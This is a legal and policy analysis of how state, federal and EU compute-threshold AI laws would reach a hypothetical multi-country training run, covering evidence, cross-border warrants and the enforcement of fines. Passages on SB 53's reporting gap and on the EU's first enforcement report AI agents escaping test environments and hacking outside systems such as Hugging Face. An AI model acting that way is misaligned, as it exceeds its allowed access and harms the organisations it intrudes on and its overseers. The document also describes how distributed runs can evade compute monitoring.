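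The Paris developer could add that it engages in foreign commerce, where courts also worry that states may undermine national policy. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reports that a December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The order gives the courts' worry some substance. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, it helped roll back or narrow laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas but did not stop the three frontier laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, but Congress can override one, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it.

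### The dispute over a federal threshold

Congress now has two thresholds to consider. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act, which uses the states' figure of 10^26. A confidential draft by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set the threshold at 10^25. It became public in October after Politico obtained it, and a company spokesperson told reporters that it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

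David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected at once, asking in a 17 October post, "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He allowed that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he added that leading models use about 10²⁷ FLOPs, a hundred times the proposed figure, and that small developers would struggle most with the costs (reported in EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

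Developers usually keep their training compute secret, but on 4 December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that "Most of the Claude models we released this year", including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Anthropic had written that "in many cases they used considerably less". *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that quotes the company, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. This is roughly how SB 53 counts compute, so most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models under Californian law. A commenter on the post guesses that the largest ones, such as Fable and Mythos, are above the threshold.

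According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his statement, McCandlish argued that better algorithms produced much of the recent progress, so a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone can miss capable models. Anthropic had called that figure a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes the company trains more efficiently.

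He also blamed the threshold for a gap in California's law. Earlier in 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not consider the hack serious enough to meet SB 53's reporting threshold. SB 53 requires incident reports only for frontier models and encourages them for smaller ones. But compute may be only part of the explanation, because the law also defines an incident narrowly. Most of the categories involve death, injury or a catastrophe that causes more than $1 billion in damage. Even with a lower compute threshold, a less harmful hack would not have to be reported unless the model had deceived its own developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

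McCandlish's figures weaken Sacks's comparison. A Claude model that took 8×10^25 FLOP used eight times the proposed threshold, so 10^25 is much closer to the frontier than a factor of a hundred suggests. Sacks's worry about startups holds up better, because computing gets cheaper and more companies will cross any fixed threshold. How much startups would suffer depends on whether Congress keeps a revenue test like the states' $500 million. The Center for Data Innovation would rather have a federal standards body write a definition based on what models can do and update it regularly. Such a definition would cover capable models trained with less compute, but a developer could no longer tell from its budget, before training starts, whether the law will apply.

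The choice also affects how much the location of a distributed run could matter in an American court. The Paris developer's argument that only the Texas share is domestic could succeed under a federal threshold of 10^26. Under a threshold of 10^25, it would fail even if the judge counted only the Texas share, because that share is almost five times the threshold. The argument could help only if the developer cut the Texas work to about 8% of the run.

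## Obtaining evidence and enforcing a penalty across borders

If the Paris developer uses 1.2×10^26 FLOP and files nothing, a regulator whose law counts the whole run still has to find out about the run, prove that the total was above the threshold, and reach a person or company that it can force to comply. If the regulator fails at any of these steps, the developer could pay nothing, even if it loses every argument about where the run took place.

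### What each party can see

Only the developer readily knows the total. It set the run's budget and pays for all three sites, and its software has to track them to merge their results.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists what cloud companies already record for billing and fraud detection, including the type of chips a customer uses, the hours, the power and the network traffic. Suppose each chip in Texas has a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and reaches 40% of it. The developer would need about 11,600 chips for 120 days to do its 4.8×10^25 FLOP there. The data-centre operator knows the number of chips and hours, but it may have to guess the percentage. If it guesses between 30% and 50%, its estimate will be between 3.6×10^25 and 6.0×10^25 FLOP. It could tell that a single model trained on those chips had passed the EU's threshold, but it would have no reason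 to suspect a run above 10^26 FLOP.

The operator must also work out whether the chips are training a model. Ansari reports that software using signals such as power and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The accuracy falls when a customer spreads the training over several cloud companies, and nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work. If one company ran all three sites, it could combine its records, but three separate operators would each see only part of the training. A developer that owned its data centres would have no outside operator to watch it.

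The host state usually has even less information. Swedish officials can see a large building and find out how much electricity it uses, and infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre. But officials can't distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation by power use alone, and Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm. Even with perfect monitoring, Sweden would learn about only 35% of the run.

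Governments therefore depend on what developers tell them. Ansari found that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had an independent technical way to check a developer's compute figures. Chips could in principle count their own operations, as some already do for debugging. It would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop those counters into ones a regulator could trust, and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

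Researchers disagree about how much harder distributed training makes the problem. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes research suggesting that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a leading model, even over many sites. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told the publication that fears of losing track of developers are overstated. A government could track those companies' chip purchases and ask cloud companies to share information about large customers. However, according to the article, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, needs less communication between chips, so a shift towards it could make runs harder to track.

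Kryś and colleagues are more worried about a developer that wants to hide. Cloud companies might notice that two groups of chips belong to one run by comparing the network addresses the chips contact and the amount of data they exchange. This would be hard unless the companies shared information, and newer training methods involve fewer exchanges. In INTELLECT-1, a run over the ordinary internet, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was too slow to deal with the risk. They expect export controls on chips to remain useful, because spreading a run out does not reduce the computing it needs. They suggest that governments also consider controls on memory speed and on the networking equipment inside servers.

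*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from advanced AI, supports that concern. It argues that rules that require only large sites to register can miss training that a developer has spread across smaller ones. It recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and thresholds for the memory and compute of clusters.

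Whistleblowing and accounting suit the Paris developer's case especially well. An employee in Paris may know the total compute without having visited any of the sites, and the company's accounts should show payments for all three. Any regulator is also likely to know of a company that has revenue above $500 million and sells its model to the public, and can ask it directly how much compute it used. A developer that lies or that nobody has heard of is a harder case.

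### E-mails in Dublin

Getty could not show that Stability AI had trained its model in Britain. A regulator that counts the whole run does not need to show where the computing took place, but it does need to show how much was used. The records showing this may be on a server in another country, and American courts have disagreed about whether an order to produce such records applies American law at home or abroad.

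In December 2013 a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for the e-mails in a Microsoft account that investigators linked to drug trafficking. The e-mails were in Dublin. Microsoft stored each user's messages near the country the user had named when signing up, without verifying the user's answer. Staff in the United States could retrieve the messages with a computer program, but Microsoft refused and handed over only the account information it kept in the United States.

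In *Microsoft v. United States* (2016), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld Microsoft's refusal. The warrant rested on the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which does not apply abroad, so the judges used the focus test from the Supreme Court's *Morrison* decision. They decided that the Act focuses on users' privacy. Microsoft would invade the customer's privacy in Dublin, where it would access the e-mails, so the warrant could not require Microsoft to retrieve them. On this reasoning, an American in Ohio could put e-mails beyond the reach of a warrant by claiming to live in Ireland.

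The court treated a company's own records differently. In 1983 it had allowed a grand jury investigating tax evasion to demand business records that Marc Rich, a Swiss commodities trading company, kept abroad. American courts had jurisdiction over the company, and that was enough to make it produce the records. Microsoft, by contrast, was storing messages that belonged to someone else. The Paris developer's plans and training logs are its own records, so the Marc Rich decision is a precedent for demanding them, even for the judges who ruled for Microsoft.

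### Files that moved between countries

Google's network raised a problem much closer to that of the hourly variant of the training run. It automatically moved some data between data centres to improve performance, and it could split a single file into pieces stored in several countries. In August 2016 the FBI obtained two warrants for the accounts of people living in the United States, in investigations of crimes committed there. Google produced only the data it could confirm was in the United States. It could not say which country some of the rest was in.

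*In re Search Warrant No. 16-960-M-01 to Google* (Rueter 2017), a magistrate judge's ruling in Pennsylvania, ordered Google to produce everything. Judge Rueter accepted, for the sake of argument, that the Act's focus was privacy, but he held that the invasion of privacy would occur in Pennsylvania, where the FBI would read the files. He reasoned that copying a file from a foreign server does not take it away from its owner, much as a police officer who writes down the serial number of a stereo has not seized the stereo, and that the search takes place when an investigator reads the file.

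He also reasoned that ruling for Google would put the data out of reach of every government's legal process. Investigators usually get evidence from abroad by asking the government of the country where it is, under a treaty on legal assistance. Here nobody knew which government to ask, and the data might have moved by the time an answer came. In any case, only Google's staff in the United States could retrieve it for investigators.

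In August 2017 a district judge upheld the order in *In re Search Warrant No. 16-960-M-1 to Google* (Sánchez, 2017). He reasoned that the deciding factors were where the provider was and where it would disclose the data. He noted that every magistrate and district judge to consider the question since the Microsoft ruling had rejected its analysis.

A weakness of Rueter's approach is that investigators can choose where to read a file. If reading it at home is always a domestic search, police in any country could read Americans' e-mails and call that a domestic search too. His reasoning about the data's uncertain location is more persuasive. Google had argued that its duty to disclose stopped at the border, even though its own software kept moving the data across it. Rueter responded by relying on a place other than where the data was stored, much as the court in *Wintersteiger* had declined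 to rely on the location of the advertiser's server. A developer that scatters its training logs across borders should expect a similar response.

Congress settled the question for these warrants in March 2018, while the Microsoft case was before the Supreme Court. The CLOUD Act added a rule, now in the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, that a provider must disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control" whether the data is inside or outside the United States. The government then obtained a new warrant under the amended law. In *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018), the Supreme Court found that the parties no longer had a live dispute and set aside the earlier judgment, so it never decided where the invasion of privacy would have occurred.

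### Which records would prove the total

The CLOUD Act applies to companies that provide communication, storage or processing services to the public, which probably includes a cloud company that rents chips to the Paris developer. A developer training its own model is not acting as such a provider, so an American authority would normally seek the developer's own papers with a subpoena, which is an order to produce documents. The table shows the likely position for the main records.

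| Record | Who holds it | What it could prove | Likely American route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute budget, merge logs and e-mails about the run | The developer | The total, and that managers knew it | Subpoena to the developer |
| Name, payment details and times of use | The data-centre operator | That the developer rented machines there | Subpoena to the operator |
| Detailed records of chip use | The data-centre operator | The amount of computing at that operator's sites | Court order |
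| Training files stored on rented machines | The operator, on the developer's behalf | Possibly the total | Warrant |

The last two rows differ because the Stored Communications Act separates records about a customer from the contents of what the customer stores. The Act, as published on GovInfo, allows the government to demand customer records only under certain conditions. Sánchez explains that a court order requires specific facts showing that the records matter to an ongoing criminal investigation. A warrant for contents requires probable cause to believe that they contain evidence of a crime, which is a higher standard.

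That could be a serious gap for a reporting law. If the only penalty for a missing report is civil, a regulator has no criminal investigation to support the order or the warrant. It would have only the developer's own papers and the basic account details, unless the legislature gave it a separate power to obtain an operator's records. The legislature could easily add that power when it creates the duty to report.

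A regulator without any records could still estimate the total training compute from the model's size and the amount of training data, using the formula C = 6ND. If its estimate were 1.2×10^26, with a possible error of 30% either way, the true figure could be as low as 8.4×10^25. The estimate would then prove that the run exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25, but not that it exceeded 10^26. A regulator therefore needs better evidence for a run close to the threshold than for one far above it, wherever the developer trained the model.

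In the hourly variant, the records would be messier but just as useful. The Texas operator can count chip-hours afterward even if nobody could have predicted them. The regulator has to count each site's work exactly once and confirm that all of the work went into the same model. The merge log would establish the link between the sites, and e-mails or payments that refer to the run by name might also do so.

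### When two governments give opposite orders

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), which defends the CLOUD Act, argues that the rule about control was not new. More than 60 countries had joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which requires each of them to be able to order a person in its territory to produce data that the person controls, with no exception for data stored abroad. The department has an interest in obtaining evidence, but the convention does support its argument on this point.

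The department accepts that even when a company controls the evidence, a court must have personal jurisdiction over it, meaning that the company needs sufficient contacts with the United States. For a foreign company, judges consider factors such as whether it seeks American customers and how many use its service. The Paris developer offers its model in California and New York, so a court might well find enough contacts. A developer in Seoul with no American customers or offices would have a much better defence.

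A company may also be unable to obey one government without disobeying another. Suppose French law forbade the developer to send its training logs to a foreign authority, while an American court ordered it to produce them. Keeping the logs on a server in Texas might not remove the conflict, because the French rule could apply to the company wherever it stores them. The Justice Department says it could narrow its request, negotiate or use a treaty instead. The CLOUD Act also gives companies a way to challenge orders that cause such conflicts, according to the law firm Shearman.

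American courts do not always defer to the foreign rule. In 1968 the Second Circuit held that a New York bank could not withhold records held in Frankfurt merely because producing them might expose it to civil claims in Germany. A developer that relied on a foreign prohibition to withhold records would probably have to show more than the possibility of a lawsuit.

A request through a treaty avoids much of the conflict, because the foreign government obtains the records under its own law, but it is slow. *United States and United Kingdom Sign the First Bilateral Agreement* cites a 2017 estimate that successful requests for data took ten months on average. If an American prosecutor asked Sweden for records on the first day of the 120-day run, an answer after ten months would arrive about six months after the run ended. That may be soon enough to punish a missing report, but it would be too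 late for a government that wanted to know about the model before its release.

The CLOUD Act allows the United States to make agreements that shorten the process by letting each country's authorities send orders directly to companies in the other. The first was with the United Kingdom. These agreements remove legal barriers to disclosure, but they cover only serious crime. The Justice Department states that they do not cover civil or administrative inquiries, so they would not help a regulator seeking a civil penalty for a missing report.

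### Who runs the data centres

If the developer refuses to cooperate, a government might turn to the companies that run its machines. Richardson and colleagues tried to estimate how many data centres outside the United States a government could reach through the operator's nationality. In 2024 they used an AI search tool to search 193 countries for projects, then checked news articles, government announcements and industry reports by hand. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it, and excluded companies that supplied only money or hardware.

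Few projects publish their number of chips, so the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity. The projects they found represented about $360 billion. The results depend heavily on whether one counts projects or money:

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% |
| Company from the host country, if neither American nor Chinese | 10% | 11% |
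| Other foreign company | 12% | Negligible |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies tended to run the expensive projects. Among projects that reportedly involved AI, they ran 27% by number and 56% by value.

A government can also reach a data centre abroad through the nationality of the company that runs it. Suppose an American cloud company runs the Swedish site. Sweden can regulate the site because it is on Swedish soil. The United States can also give orders to the company because it is American, and could ask it for the records without sending anyone to Sweden. The company may also have a local subsidiary, as Microsoft had in Dublin. An Irish subsidiary is an Irish company, so an American order would depend on the parent's control over the subsidiary's records or staff.

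Richardson and colleagues go on to estimate how much of the world's computing capacity the United States might reach. They start from another research group's estimate that 54% of it is on American soil, and add the American share of the remaining 46%:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

The result is 76%, which the researchers call a rough approximation. It counts projects without an identified operator as not run by American companies. If American companies ran all of those projects, the figure would be about 93%. But the researchers may have missed many Chinese data centres, because China publishes little about them, and including those would lower the American share. Money is also an imperfect measure, because large buyers may get discounts on chips and construction costs vary between countries.

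The data cannot show whether an order to an operator would succeed. An operator may be unable to tell what its customer is training, and the host government may object to a foreign order. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate with the countries concerned. The data also do not show which sites developers use for large training runs, so a data centre counted in the 48% may never take part in one.

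Proving the size of a run at several sites may require records from more than one operator. If an American company runs the sites in Texas and Sweden and a Japanese company runs the third, American authorities could obtain records for 9.0×10^25 FLOP from the American company. That is 75% of the run but still below 10^26. They would need the Japanese company's records or the developer's own to prove the rest. If the American company ran all three sites, its records alone could be enough.

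### The Commission's first months of enforcement

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its main powers are to demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92), require corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Its AI Office also runs a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million.

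The power to demand documents suits the reporting problem well because the Commission can send its request to the provider that sells the model in the EU without first having to find the data centres. It sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But it has few people to check the answers. Just before the powers took effect, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit for evaluating models had 36 staff.

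The Commission's first major test involves OpenAI and Anthropic, which over the summer disclosed accidents in which models left their test environments during cybersecurity tests and entered other organisations' systems without permission. In October the AI Office asked both companies for more information (Yicai, *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查*, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month.

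The case shows how hard it can be for the EU to learn of an incident, as well as what power the Commission has. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped to pass the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers what happened, because it excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. Neither company has its headquarters in the EU, but the Commission could put its questions to them directly because they sell their models there.

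The US Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June 2026, and the models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic is based in San Francisco, so the department could act against the company directly rather than through the operators of its data centres. The action concerned access to finished models, not a missing report, but it is still evidence that a government can act quickly against a developer on its own territory.

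### Collecting a fine from the Paris developer

The European Commission would have the easiest case against the Paris developer. It could request the merge logs and compute budget from the headquarters, wherever the developer stored them. If the developer refused or sent false figures, the AI Act would let the Commission fine it for that as well. A fine could be enforced against the developer's bank accounts and other property in France. None of this would require help from Texas or Japan.

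California and New York would find enforcement harder. Each could sue in its own courts based on the developer's sales to people in the state. If California won a $1 million penalty and the developer had no property in the United States, French courts would probably not collect it, because courts do not normally enforce another government's fines. California could look for money that American customers owed the developer, or for an American subsidiary. A developer that wanted to keep selling in California would also have a good reason to pay, since ignoring a court order could put those sales at risk.

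Laws that apply to anyone who sells a model in the territory have a practical advantage over laws based on the location of machines, because the sales that create the duty also give the regulator leverage over a developer that refuses to comply. The advantage is smaller if the developer gives its model away, since there may be no payments to seize, and it disappears if the developer never releases the model.

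A law based on where the machines are could still reach a developer with no customers in the state, but mainly through the data centre's operator. If 2% of a run took place in Buffalo and New York treated that as development in the state, it could demand records from the data centre there. Those records would cover 2.4×10^24 FLOP, a small fraction of the computation New York would have to prove. The developer could also move that work elsewhere before the next run.

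Moving the computation from hour to hour would not protect the Paris developer from any of these measures, because the people who know the total would still be in Paris, and so would much of the property that a court could seize. The developer would be better protected if its managers, records and money were all in a country that refused to cooperate and it sold nothing in the EU or the United States. It would then be just as hard to reach even if it trained its model in a single building.

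### A run with no company in charge

A decentralised run reverses some of these difficulties. Suppose 400 people on several continents each contribute 3.0×10^23 FLOP to one model, for the same total of 1.2×10^26. Kryś and colleagues describe networks in which newcomers can join without anyone's approval and others check their work using cryptographic proofs. If those proofs are public, a regulator might find it easier to add up the run than to see inside a private company's data centres. But it would not know whom to hold responsible for the report.

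Each contributor could say that 3.0×10^23 floating-point operations is far below the EU's threshold of 10^25 and the 10^26 used in California and New York. Even if New York's definition of a group acting in concert covered the contributors, the regulator would have to identify people in many countries and pursue each one for a small part of the work. Removing a few contributors would achieve little, because the network can reorganise itself and accept replacements. Kryś and colleagues add that such a network might have no obvious point at which a government could shut it down, during training or when people later used the model.

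The 2025 paper also points out that no training network had yet become fully decentralised. Most had at least a central server that merged the results or an organisation that assigned the work. The startups in this field had raised about $145 million, so they had offices, bank accounts and directors. A regulator could treat a startup that directed a run as the developer and send it the request for information.

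If no such company exists, the remaining options are to restrict access to hardware and distribution of the finished model. Some contributors may rent their chips from cloud companies, which can identify them and cut off their access. Governments can control sales of the most powerful chips and ask websites that host the model to remove it. These measures might slow a run or limit the use of its results, but they would not produce the missing report, because there may be no single participant who knows enough to write it or has a legal duty to file it.
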